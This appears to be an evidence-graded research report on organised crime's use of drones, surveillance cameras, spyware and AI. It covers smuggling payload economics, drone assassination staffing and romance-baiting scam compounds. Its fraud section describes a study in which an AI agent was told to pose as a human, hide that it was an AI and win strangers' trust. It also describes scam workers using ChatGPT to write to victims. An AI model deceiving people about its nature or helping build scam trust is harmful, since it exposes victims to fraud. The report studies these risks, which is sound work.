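The first job was to fly 30 hand grenades across a border. At 310 grams each, they weigh 9.3 kilograms, so the drone had to lift at least 10 kilograms. The pilots also wanted a range of at least 40 kilometres to keep both teams well away from the border. Three or four people could do the job for $5,000 to $10,000. Grenades that cost $10 to $30 each can sell for €135 to €450 in Sweden, so the load could bring in about €4,000 to €13,500. The pilots considered the flight feasible but a poor investment, especially if the smugglers destroyed the drone after delivery. Tobacco would be more profitable because cartons are lighter, the smugglers could avoid paying bribes and the risks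 would be far lower. Drugs would also have a better profit margin.

Ten AK-47 rifles would be much harder to smuggle. Each weighs around 6.5 kilograms with a full magazine, so the same type of aircraft could carry only one or two. The smugglers would need several flights, with different launch sites and separate teams to collect the guns. The pilots thought this extremely unlikely across Ukraine's borders, given the risk of capture. But smugglers do fly weapons from Egypt into Israel, where the authorities confirmed at least ten interceptions in 2024. The terrain there is different, and some buyers may want the guns badly enough to make the risk worthwhile.

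For a drone assassination in a city, staffing was a bigger constraint than payload. The plan called for two people to operate the drone and six to follow the victim around the clock. Hiring a hitman could be cheaper. A drone made more sense when gunmen couldn't reach the target, such as a heavily guarded politician, or when the group wanted to display its power.

Ground robots did worse. They could carry heavy loads, but most needed firm, fairly level terrain and an operator within about 10 kilometres. Dips and obstacles also interrupted their radio signal.

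The pilots knew the machines well, but their answers are grade 4 evidence about hypothetical crimes. They fly with an army's support, and Ginn and Goodwin caution that the pilots' experience may not transfer to other places. Ginn and Goodwin expect criminals to use drones mainly for smuggling and surveillance, and less often for attacks. This fits the costs in the exercise, but attack data can't test it. Successful drug deliveries leave no public trace, although a bomb that hits a village may be recorded in ACLED's database.

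### Training and cables from Ukraine

The exercise also showed how much drone operations still depend on pilots and engineers, which makes training valuable. Chávez and Swed had found that ties to other armed groups were the best predictor of drone adoption. Criminals can acquire the same practical knowledge in the war in Ukraine without such an ally.

In 2025 Mexico's national intelligence centre reportedly sent Ukraine's security service a confidential memo saying it suspected Mexican volunteers of joining Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. This account comes from an Intelligence Online article cited in *Intelligence Report Suggests Cartel Members Enlisted in Ukraine to Learn Drone Warfare* (Socalj, 2025). That October, reports emerged of a cartel member who had gone to Ukraine for this training and planned to use it in crime afterwards. These are grade 3 claims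 about what volunteers intended, and they don't establish how many returned home or whether the training changed any cartel's attacks.

GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes how combat footage, tactical analysis and technical expertise from Ukraine circulate online, which means criminals can learn a good deal without travelling. Mexican groups also turned to former Colombian soldiers for help with explosives, InSight Crime told Amaya. In Colombia, dissident guerrilla factions recruited explosives experts from the old conflict. The war in Ukraine may have sped up the spread of drone tactics, but part of the expertise was already in Latin America.

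The fibre-optic drone is one device that has spread from the war. It unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's video, so there is no radio control signal to jam. The Ukrainian pilots thought the cable would make such a drone very difficult to fly through a crowded city. CJNG has experimented with fibre-optic control, according to the NCITE findings in Small Wars Journal.

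Cable-guided drones are no more autonomous than radio-controlled ones, because the cable keeps a human in control all the way to the target. AI guidance is another way to get round jamming, so a group that can already do that with a cable has less reason to pay for it.

### Narco-submarines without crews

Most narco-submarines are semi-submersibles, boats that travel just below the surface with a crew inside. Ginn and Goodwin describe one, seized by Colombian authorities, that had a range of 13,000 kilometres and room for 7.3 tonnes of cocaine.

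Uncrewed smuggling vessels exist, but there is little evidence that traffickers use them regularly. Soon after a drone seizure in 2021, Spanish police broke up a network that was building underwater drones able to carry up to 200 kilograms. In July 2025 the Colombian navy announced that it had found an uncrewed semi-submersible with a satellite antenna and no drugs aboard. In early 2026 Brookings still described the vessels that carry cocaine as crewed and expected marine drones to take over some of the work within a few years.

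The sea drones that the Ukrainian pilots discussed can travel 800 to 1,100 kilometres with 300 to 650 kilograms of cargo. That range is too short for the route from Latin America to Europe by way of West Africa, but enough for a trip within the Caribbean or from a larger ship to the coast. Ukraine's Magura, a sea drone that has sunk Russian warships, costs about $250,000 to $300,000. Ginn and Goodwin regard the price as a barrier for all but the most sophisticated groups. It may not be much of a barrier for those groups, because 500 kilograms of cocaine is worth about $16.8 million wholesale in Britain, more than fifty times the cost of the boat. Limited range, small cargo space and the difficulty of operating at sea seem more likely than price to keep traffickers using crewed vessels.

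Taking the crew off a boat doesn't make it an AI system either, since someone on land can steer it through a satellite link.

### Where AI comes in

In the best-documented cases, people controlled the criminal drones. UNMAS describes the armed drones in Colombia as "mainly remote operated", with explosives that the operator releases remotely. FPV attacks need a pilot watching the video feed, as do the fibre-optic drones that CJNG has tried. Ginn and Goodwin conclude that current systems largely rely on humans to choose targets.

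Many of these aircraft also contain an autopilot, ordinary control software that can keep a drone level, hold it in place against the wind or return it to its launch point. Some autopilots can fly a whole route through preset coordinates, which would not in itself count as AI. In the grenade scenario, an experienced pilot would programme the crossing in advance, which would remove the need for a radio link along the way. Real smugglers probably do this too, but reports of seized drones rarely describe how they were flying, so the number of criminal flights that followed a preset route is unknown.

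As of late 2026, the main studies of criminal drones in Latin America, including the published NCITE findings and the work of UNMAS and GI-TOC, document no confirmed case of a criminal group using a drone that used AI to identify or follow its own target in an attack. According to Small Wars Journal, researchers at NCITE's February 2026 webinar predicted that new technologies, including AI-enabled autonomy, "will greatly enhance" cartel operations. UNMAS mentions only concern that armed groups might develop autonomous capabilities.

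Some descriptions make the drones sound more intelligent than the evidence warrants. Amaya notes that InSight Crime has reported coordinated "swarm" attacks in Colombia's Catatumbo region and ELN drones with thermal cameras. Several pilots attacking at the same time can look like a swarm to witnesses, even if no software coordinates the aircraft. A thermal camera helps a person see in the dark, but the person still has to identify what it shows.

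The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that criminals have never tried AI targeting. ACLED records the type of drone only when its sources mention it, and a villager who survives an explosion can't tell whether a pilot or a program was steering the drone. The explosion may also destroy the onboard software that investigators would need to examine. Many consumer drones can also use trained vision software to keep a moving person or car in the picture, and a lookout who switched on that feature would be using AI, probably without anyone recording it.

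Still, criminals have good reasons not to use AI targeting yet. Houses and police stations don't move, and many of the civilians cartels attack have no jammers. Brookings adds that precision is still difficult for criminal groups, but that they can often do without it. The Ukrainian pilots considered an AI "hunter mode" for the assassination scenario, in which the drone would track a person or licence plate by itself. They judged that it would be unreliable, cost more than a human pilot and need software that was hard to obtain, although all three obstacles were shrinking.

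Ukrainian forces already use drones with AI guidance. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that, according to Ginn and Goodwin, lets a drone identify and engage targets independently. A cartel that could buy a reliable module like this would not need to develop the AI itself and could use less skilled pilots. The best early sign of that change would be finding such a module in a seized drone, since more attacks or larger bombs could just as easily come from having more human pilots.

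## How do criminal groups watch the state and the public?

A drone can show a criminal group where a patrol is, but only until the battery runs out. To find out who is talking to the police, the group has to follow people for days and learn whom they meet. The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of a cartel doing this.

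### The hacker and the FBI official

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's Sinaloa cartel, a person connected to the cartel told the FBI's case agent that the cartel had hired a hacker who offered a range of services for exploiting phones and other devices. The hacker had watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest", including an FBI assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain the phone's location and a record of calls made and received. The hacker also followed the attaché through Mexico City's camera system and identified people the attaché met. According to the case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources or cooperating witnesses.

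The evidence for these events is grade 3, although an audit would normally count as grade 1. The auditors were examining how well the FBI protects itself from surveillance, and the FBI supplied the case as an illustration. They don't report examining the hacker's files or the camera system's logs, so the audit is firm evidence only that the FBI told them this had happened. The story of the hiring began with someone close to the cartel. The claim about the killings rests on the case agent, who was better placed than most officials to know about the events.

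The audit gives no death toll and no date for the hacking, which must have taken place in 2018 or earlier. Satter noted for Reuters, in *Sinaloa cartel hacked phones and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants*, that the audit did not identify the hacker, the attaché or the victims. The headline's "informants" is also narrower than the audit's "potential sources or cooperating witnesses", some of whom may never have told the FBI anything.

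It is also unclear how the hacker got the phone data. One passage of the audit mentions only the phone number, while another describes the hacker compromising the phone. Phone companies also hold call records and location data, so a bribed employee or a break-in at the company could have produced the same information. In that case, securing the attaché's handset would not have helped.

The audit does not mention AI in this case. As far as the audit shows, the hacker chose a target by watching who used the embassy, then followed that person from camera to camera.

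### Lookouts and the cameras they put up

Most criminal surveillance is much less sophisticated. Brookings points out that groups holding territory for extortion or drug sales have traditionally needed lookouts as well as gunmen. A lookout can ask a stranger what they are doing there or follow someone round a corner. But lookouts need wages and sleep, and the police can arrest and question them.

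The strongest evidence about lookouts is their equipment, such as the radios the Mexican army seized from the Zetas' network. Accounts of what individual lookouts reported over those radios are mostly grade 3.

Hidden cameras let a criminal group watch a street without keeping someone on the corner. In May 2015, officials in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas announced that a cartel had been using at least 39 of them in Reynosa, across the border from Texas. The cameras drew power from the electric lines above the street and connected to the internet through phone cables on the same poles, according to the Associated Press' *Cartel surveillance cameras found in Mexican border city* (2015). That July, when soldiers found 18 more, the Associated Press reported that several cameras pointed at an army base and others covered the street outside the attorney general's offices.

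Later equipment was no more advanced. In 2024, soldiers in San Luis Río Colorado, a Sonora city on the Arizona border, removed what looked like ordinary porch cameras wrapped in duct tape, some of them attached to palm trees. ABC News' *Mexican authorities uncover 24 drug cartel surveillance cameras* reports that prosecutors blamed lookouts for installing them. If so, the cameras extended the lookouts' view rather than replacing the lookouts.

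By 2026, Mexican authorities were removing hundreds of what they call "parasite" cameras. In Ciudad Juárez, federal forces took down 353 between the start of the year and 16 June, or one every 11 hours, according to an internal federal report cited in López Landó's *Aseguran una cámara “parásita” cada 11 horas en Juárez* (2026). Tamaulipas removed more than 1,000 between January 2025 and late November 2026, according to El Mercurio de Tamaulipas' *Más de mil cámaras irregulares fuera de las calles* (2026).

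These totals count unauthorised cameras, and it is uncertain how many belonged to criminals. The armed forces say criminal groups use such cameras to support their operations, but local authorities in Juárez have repeatedly denied that organised crime runs a parallel network there. The city's police chief said he takes down any lamp-post camera that has no owner, so a removal doesn't show who was using the camera. Tamaulipas officials did not specify how many of the 1,000 cameras in their total were connected with crime.

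Officials elsewhere have been more open about this uncertainty. In Aguascalientes, the authorities removed about 250 cameras, which owners can reclaim by showing an invoice. Many never do, but the state's security secretary told reporters that he could not say the unclaimed cameras belonged to criminals, according to Díaz (2026), in *Retiran Autoridades 250 Cámaras Parásitas*. The headline of Crítica's *Operativo coordinado asegura 51 cámaras de videovigilancia utilizadas para "halconeo" en Sonora* (2026) treats the cameras as tools for lookouts, but the article explains that this is only a line of investigation and that seizing a camera does not prove a crime.

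A removed camera is therefore grade 1 evidence that somebody was filming a street, but the claim that a cartel owned it usually remains at grade 3. Investigators could identify the owner by tracing the camera's internet account or finding the screen that received its footage, but the removal figures don't show how often they try.

Groups also watch the people who live around them. In Guatemala, police took down 493 cameras in the first eight and a half months of 2026 that criminal groups had allegedly used to track residents and the authorities, according to *Cámaras clandestinas* (2026) by the Ministerio de Gobernación, which is responsible for the police. The ministry's *Desinstalan cámaras ilegales en tres colonias de la zona 21* (2026) describes a smaller operation in which officers removed 32 cameras from three neighbourhoods. According to investigators, criminals used these cameras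 to exercise control as well as to watch. These are grade 3 claims, but the purpose is plausible. A camera on a residential street can show who visits a neighbour, whether the police came, and when a shopkeeper who claims to have no money for the extortion fee takes a delivery.

### Getting into the state's own systems

A city's official camera system covers far more ground than a few dozen porch cameras, and a group that gets into it doesn't need to install anything. State databases and police officers can also provide information that street cameras can't capture, such as the date of the next raid. The Mexico City case is the best-known example of gaining access by hacking.

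Bribery may be easier, since the person bribed already has a password. In 2026, US prosecutors charged the governor of Sinaloa and nine other current and former officials with conspiring with the cartel. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's statement *Governor of Sinaloa and Nine Current and Former Mexican Officials*, the indictment alleges that the defendants abused their offices in exchange for massive bribes. It also alleges that some police officials kidnapped people they suspected of cooperating with American investigators. Although an indictment is a court document, its claims are untested accusations, so they are still grade 3.

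La Silla Rota summarises a newspaper investigation in which people linked to two factions of the Sinaloa cartel said that municipal and state police regularly leaked information about military operations. The four people interviewed all worked with the cartel and might have exaggerated their connections. Still, their account fits the charges, and the surveillance it describes needs no technology beyond a phone.

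Criminal groups might also watch the state through companies that sell it security equipment. On 29 September 2026, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, announced measures against the Sinaloa cartel's Los Mayos faction in *Counter Narcotics, Counter Terrorism, Iran-related, and Non-Proliferation Designations* (2026). The companies it sanctioned included Inteliproof Efficient, a Tijuana firm that had supplied security and intelligence technology to Baja California's prosecutors and state security ministry. The Treasury linked the firm to a network that supports the cartel.

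Mexico disputes the alleged link, which is a grade 3 claim. Aristegui Noticias' *Empresa sancionada por OFAC no implica riesgo para BC* reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum said the country's financial intelligence unit had found irregularities in some of the sanctioned companies but no proof of links to criminal groups. She also said her security cabinet had no evidence that Inteliproof had compromised sensitive information. The idea that the cartel used the firm to see police data is only a possibility.

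Criminal groups can destroy official cameras that they can't or don't want to get into. After the arrest of a suspected armed-group member in April 2026, attackers shot at surveillance cameras in at least ten places around Reynosa, according to KRGV's *Reynosa arrest of armed group member sparks roadblocks* (2026).

### Spyware, bought and feared

Spyware is software that secretly copies information from a phone, such as messages, calls and location. It runs on the phone itself, so it can read messages that an app encrypts before sending. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

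Mexican government agencies had access to such tools. Forbidden Stories' *Spying on Mexican journalists* reports that Mexico was long one of NSO Group's biggest clients. It also cites a senior DEA official's estimate that about 20 spyware companies had sold to Mexican federal and state police. *Mexico* (Schilis-Gallego and Lakhani, 2020), from the same investigative project, puts the number at up to 25.

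The claim that corrupt officials helped cartels obtain spyware comes from an unnamed senior DEA official, who spoke to Schilis-Gallego and Lakhani. In the text Canal Meio reproduced, the official says that police who had the technology "would just sell it to the cartels". This is a grade 3 claim, with no product, cartel or date specified. There is no publicly confirmed case of a cartel buying commercial spyware.

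Evidence that Pegasus was abused in Mexico is stronger. *Reckless VI* (2018), a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, counted 24 known targets of abusive Pegasus surveillance there. This doesn't establish that a cartel operated Pegasus against anyone, though readers might assume so because the report opens with the murder of Javier Valdez Cárdenas, a journalist in Sinaloa who investigated cartels.

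A corrupt officer could infect a phone on a cartel's behalf without handing over the spyware, and this would be very hard to detect. A forensic examination of the victim's phone would point to a government customer, and sales rules that require checks only on the official buyer would not reveal the arrangement.

Vanda Felbab-Brown, who wrote the Brookings commentary, found in her 2025 research that people in areas of intense cartel activity, such as rural Baja California and Jalisco, feared that criminal groups had acquired Pegasus or a similar tool and broken into mobile networks. Many were increasingly reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects even on standard encrypted apps. Her fieldwork is grade 2 evidence that people are afraid, but not that the groups have spyware. Even without spyware, the fear can help a cartel by keeping witnesses from calling the police.

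### What AI would add

All four routes produce more information than a small group can easily examine. Suppose a gang has 50 street cameras, which record 1,200 hours of video a day. A person who watches four screens for an eight-hour shift can cover 32 of those hours, so the gang would need about 38 people to watch everything. It would probably leave most of the footage unwatched and check a recording only after something had gone wrong.

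Trained models could reduce this work. One model could pick out the moments when a person or vehicle appears. Another could convert number plates into text, so that the gang could search a month of video for one car. Face-recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photographs of known people. Pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The gang would first need those photographs, perhaps from police officers' social media accounts.

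Linking the results to phone records is mostly ordinary database work. If an unmarked police car passes a camera on four different days, and only one phone is nearby all four times, the phone probably belongs to someone in the car. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General cites 2015 research in which four card transactions were enough to identify an anonymous cardholder 90% of the time. It also describes a crime boss who suspected an employee of informing and checked the employee's call log for numbers connected with law enforcement. Software could make the same check on thousands of logs, but the gang would still have to obtain them by hacking, bribery or some other means.

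False matches would be a serious problem. Suppose the gang's cameras capture 20,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 to somebody on a list of police officers, producing 20 false alarms. If two real officers also walked past and the software caught both, 20 of the 22 alerts would still be wrong. Poor light and badly placed cameras could raise the error rate. A group that didn't have someone check each match might attack the wrong people, but checking would bring back some of the labour it had hoped to save.

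There appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal group using AI to search its footage or to link faces, plates and phone records. In a December 2022 memo reproduced in the audit, the inspector general warned that advances in facial recognition and data mining had made it easier for criminal networks, among others, to identify FBI staff, but the memo's public text gives no example of a criminal group doing so.

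As with drones, this absence is weak evidence, since police who take a camera off a pole learn little about the software it was connected to. Some consumer cameras also come with a trained model that sends an alert when it detects a person, so a lookout with a cheap porch camera may already be using AI in a minor way. A group with access to a government system could do much more without buying or building anything. If that system can search for faces or licence plates, a bribed operator can run the search.

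## How far has AI automated organised fraud?

People who worked for fraud syndicates have described using AI every day, whereas claims that cartels use AI in their drones or cameras rest mostly on inference. The workers' accounts concern romance-baiting, a scam in which a stranger courts or befriends someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Many people call it "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims.

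Romance-baiting scammers work almost entirely by text message, so their work is an obvious candidate for automation with LLMs. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from inside scam compounds to learn how much of the work was already automated this way. They then tested whether an LLM could win a stranger's trust in a week.

### Hook, line and sinker

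Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of the scam hook, line and sinker. The hook is the first contact. Workers send texts that look like wrong numbers, or approach people through dating and social media profiles. In the first few conversations they have to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background and investment experience. Their team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep raising doubts. Workers move the rest to an encrypted app, where the original platform can no longer see the conversation.

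The line is the slow stage, in which the worker spends weeks or months sending friendly daily messages while posing as someone rich, attractive and self-made. One survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, posed as a successful woman in her thirties from the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. The worker gradually brings up investing as something the new friend happens to be good at. If the target wants a video call, the company may use face-swapping software or bring in a stand-in for a few minutes.

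In the sinker stage, the scammers steal the target's money. The target puts a small sum into a trading website that the syndicate controls, sees a profit and can often withdraw some of it. The scammers then press for larger deposits. When the target tries to take the money out, they invent taxes and fees, and they keep collecting until the target runs out of money or gives up. A trafficked worker in Cambodia said that a copy of such a website, including its source code, cost a little over $200 online.

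Junior workers never reach this last stage, because they have to hand the conversation over to senior staff once they have gained a target's trust. Gressel and colleagues mapped a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staff numbers confirmed by the division's human resources employees. About 87% of the staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical systems. Managers punished missed quotas with violence, which made the compounds places of criminal rule as well as fraud.

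Gressel and colleagues describe the work of that 87% as scripted conversation that a model could easily take over. But the figure comes from one division, and other companies may split the work differently. It also measures headcount rather than income, and the 40 people at the top do the work that brings in most of the money.

### What the workers used AI for

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held other positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty of them said they used it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Their companies had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear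 of government surveillance.

The researchers classed a use as routine if at least 75% of the 34 described it. Workers routinely asked ChatGPT to rewrite rough drafts in a style such as "upper-class professional". They translated messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. They also pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole chat, and asked for a reply. Face-swapping in short video calls was routine too.

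Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials. Some companies had a model write a different opening message for each target, and some managers handed out prompts that had worked well. A few were testing whether one worker could use a model to answer several victims at once.

In all the routine text work, a person still decides what to ask for, reads the answer and pastes it into the chat. This is assistance rather than automation, but a company no longer needs workers who write well in the victim's language. Gressel and colleagues saw increasing automation of first contact and early trust-building, but nobody told them of a model that handled the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists still handled extraction. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. Someone also has to improvise when the victim resists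 and make sure the fake platform shows the right numbers.

These interviews are grade 2 evidence, the best available on AI inside any criminal organisation. Their main weakness is the sample, because NGOs and survivor networks introduced the researchers to people who were already safe, and several of the 34 may have come from the same compounds. The interviews therefore do not establish that every compound uses ChatGPT. They also ended in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the pilots may have grown.

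### A seven-day test of trust

For their experiment, Gressel and colleagues built an AI agent to carry out the trust-building stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and GPT-4o wrote summaries and replaced it during outages. Other software split long replies into short messages, added typos, delayed answers by a few minutes and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Each morning the agent received its persona, the day's agenda and summaries of earlier chats, so that it could refer back to those chats. A single instruction stopped it from admitting that it was an AI.

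Twenty-two participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was the AI agent and the other was a person recruited from a university, but participants believed both were people. Both partners followed the same general plan from scam playbooks. On the last day, each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

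Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one, based on an average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007). If people trusted both equally, a difference at least this large would appear in only about seven of 1,000 experiments. The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and weaker in judgements of reliability (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. When asked to install an app, 46% installed the AI's and 18% installed the human's, or roughly 10 people and 4 people.

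Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but that is doubtful with so few people. Every participant met both partners, so the result depends on how many installed both apps. On an exact two-sided McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, the gap passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. If nobody installed both, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, the AI a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred one app to the other.

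The human partners also probably did worse than a syndicate's workers would, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. The partners had six hours of training and took part alongside their other work duties, whereas compound workers train for weeks and then do little else, under threat. The AI may have outperformed the human partners partly because it was more attentive and always available to talk.

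Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending savings to a stranger. Because participants had agreed to chat every day, the experiment couldn't test the first contact, when many real targets stop replying. However, most participants came from a university community and were probably more used to digital technology than typical victims, so they may have been harder to fool.

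The experiment is more convincing as evidence that a model can keep up the pretence of being human. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. Several suspected an AI, but nearly all of these decided they were talking to a person. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that there were noticeable signs and that an earlier warning would have helped.

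### Persuasion at human speed

Larger experiments support the idea that models can persuade people to give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Each tried by text to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a control group that chatted about something else. The experiment had 2,888 participants, and the typical conversation took ten minutes.

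The charity was real and participants could lose at most £1, so the study didn't test fraud. The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Fading over months matters less in romance-baiting, because the scammer keeps talking to the victim until the money arrives.

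The AI's advantage appears to come from the length and speed of its replies. In related experiments on political opinions, AI systems beat elite debaters with replies that averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero.

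A scam agent faces a similar restriction. Someone who claims to be texting between work projects can't produce 294 words in under a second, and the agent in the seven-day experiment aimed for 10 to 30 words at a time. The large advantage over human experts would probably disappear in such a conversation. But even the slowed-down model matched coached elite debaters, and syndicates have few people with that level of skill. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since whether they felt a partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of false claims the partner made.

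### Is trafficked labour still cheaper?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model through an API. An API lets a customer's software send text to the model, and the customer pays for each use. The insiders' comparison included no prices, but a rough calculation can test whether it was plausible.

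Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Before each reply, the model has to read the persona, the summaries and the recent messages again, so nearly all the cost comes from reading. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- The conversation lasts 30 days, with 20 replies a day from the scammer. This fits the simulated scam chats that Gressel and colleagues wrote for another test, which had 30 to 50 turns a day from both sides together.
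- The model reads 6,000 tokens and writes 50 for each reply. Summaries and other background tasks double the bill.
- The price is $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the list price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, when insiders were making the comparison.
- A worker handles 30 conversations at once and costs the syndicate $20 a day, including food, housing, guards, any pay and a share of the price paid to traffickers.

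Reading then costs 36 cents a day and writing 1.5 cents, for a total of 37.5 cents. Doubling that gives 75 cents, compared with 67 cents per conversation per day for the worker.

| Who writes the messages | Cost per day | Cost per 30-day conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Worker costing $20 a day | $0.67 | $20.00 |
| Worker costing $5 a day | $0.17 | $5.00 |
| Model at the 2025 list price | $0.75 | $22.50 |
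| Model at a tenth of that price | $0.075 | $2.25 |

The insiders' claim is therefore only just plausible for a leading model in 2025. An 11% price cut would make the model cheaper than a worker who costs $20 a day, and a 78% cut would make it cheaper than one who costs $5 a day. Smaller commercial models already sold for less than a tenth of Claude's price in 2025, and a syndicate could run an open-weight model on its own computers. The cost of messages is therefore probably no longer a barrier.

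The worker's $20 is the least certain number in the calculation, and the true cost must vary between compounds. A syndicate that has already paid for its workers and buildings saves little by leaving them idle, and its cheapest improvement is to give the workers a chatbot. A $20 monthly subscription, spread over 30 conversations, adds 67 cents to each. This may explain why copying and pasting from it became routine while full automation remained at the pilot stage.

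Small differences in cost matter less than success rates. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 ends with a victim losing $50,000, so the average conversation brings in $50. At the 2025 list price, the model costs $2.50 more per conversation than the $20-a-day worker, and a 5% relative improvement in the success rate would cover the difference. But if the cheap model is slightly less convincing, it could lose more money than it saves. Nobody has published a comparison of real scam revenue from models and trafficked workers.

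People still seem to do much of the work in organised fraud. INTERPOL (2026) reported in March that scam centres were growing in number and scale and involved hundreds of thousands of people. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that romance-baiting payments have dropped during the Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022. She based this on payment records from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and offered it as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important part in the scams. Fully automated scams would not need to stop for a holiday, but the dip could also occur because money launderers take the week off.

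Gressel and colleagues expect the first two stages to be fully automated eventually, partly because police can raid a compound more easily than they can shut down a program running on rented computers. This is a grade 4 claim. Falling prices make full automation more likely, but the 2025 interviews don't show that it has happened.

### How much money, and how much of it involves AI

The loss figures are large, but none measures how much money criminals made by using AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-enabled scams are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

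The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated losses from online scams at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* (2026). The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026) says the victims were in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, and gives losses of $18 billion to $38 billion for 2023. If the 2023 estimate covered fewer countries, losses grew less than these numbers suggest.

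The UN figure covers scams whether or not they involved AI. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* notes that the agency documented criminals using generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud. This is evidence that criminals use these tools, but it doesn't establish what share of the losses the tools caused.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is based on what victims report and covers about a million complaints of internet crime, with total losses of $20.9 billion. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) contained information related to AI, and these accounted for about 4% of the losses ($893 million). Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

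These percentages almost certainly understate AI use. Someone who lost money to romance-baiting can't tell whether ChatGPT polished the messages, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, most of it run by organised groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If the 34 insiders' experience was typical, AI helped write many of the scammers' messages.

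Victims can also wrongly blame AI when the fraudster was a convincing human. Some complaints may be about fake investments in AI rather than frauds that used AI. The comparison tables for victims over 60 have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so they can't show a trend.

Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion worldwide in 2025, of which it had identified at least $14 billion by January 2026. The rest is a projection, because the company usually finds more scam accounts later. It treats a scam as linked to AI if the scam's accounts paid Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, deepfakes or LLMs. According to Burns Koven, scams with such a link took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams.

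This doesn't show that AI made any scam 4.5 times more lucrative. Asia Times, which republished the Chainalysis analysis, explains that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. Those scammers are counted in the comparison group, probably along with any who use ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Large operations can also afford more tools, and they have more accounts in which a payment to an AI vendor might appear.

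Another Chainalysis result shows how much size could distort the comparison. Scams whose operators bought phishing kits, which contain templates for fake websites, were 688 times "more effective" in dollar terms than regular scams. Some of these kits probably cost less than $500. It is much more likely that successful groups buy kits than that a kit multiplies a group's income by 688.

The higher revenue of AI-linked scams also seems to come more from wider reach than from stronger persuasion. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, 9.3 times the $518 for other scams, but they also received about nine times as many transfers (35.1 a day against 3.89). Revenue per transfer was therefore almost the same, at $138 and $133, though this is only a rough check because it divides medians by averages. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the pattern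 as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, so its data can't show how any of them changed after buying AI.

INTERPOL said in March 2026 that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but did not explain how it calculated the figure. The number matches the Chainalysis ratio, which measures revenue rather than profit, though INTERPOL may have reached it independently. Until INTERPOL's method is clear, the two figures shouldn't count as independent evidence.

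In a separate assessment of Africa, INTERPOL reports that cybercrime losses have grown from $192 million to $484 million since 2024. It names AI-facilitated scams as a main cause, alongside stolen login details and automated attempts to manipulate people. The assessment draws on a survey of 36 member countries, so the evidence for AI's role rests largely on what national authorities believed and reported.

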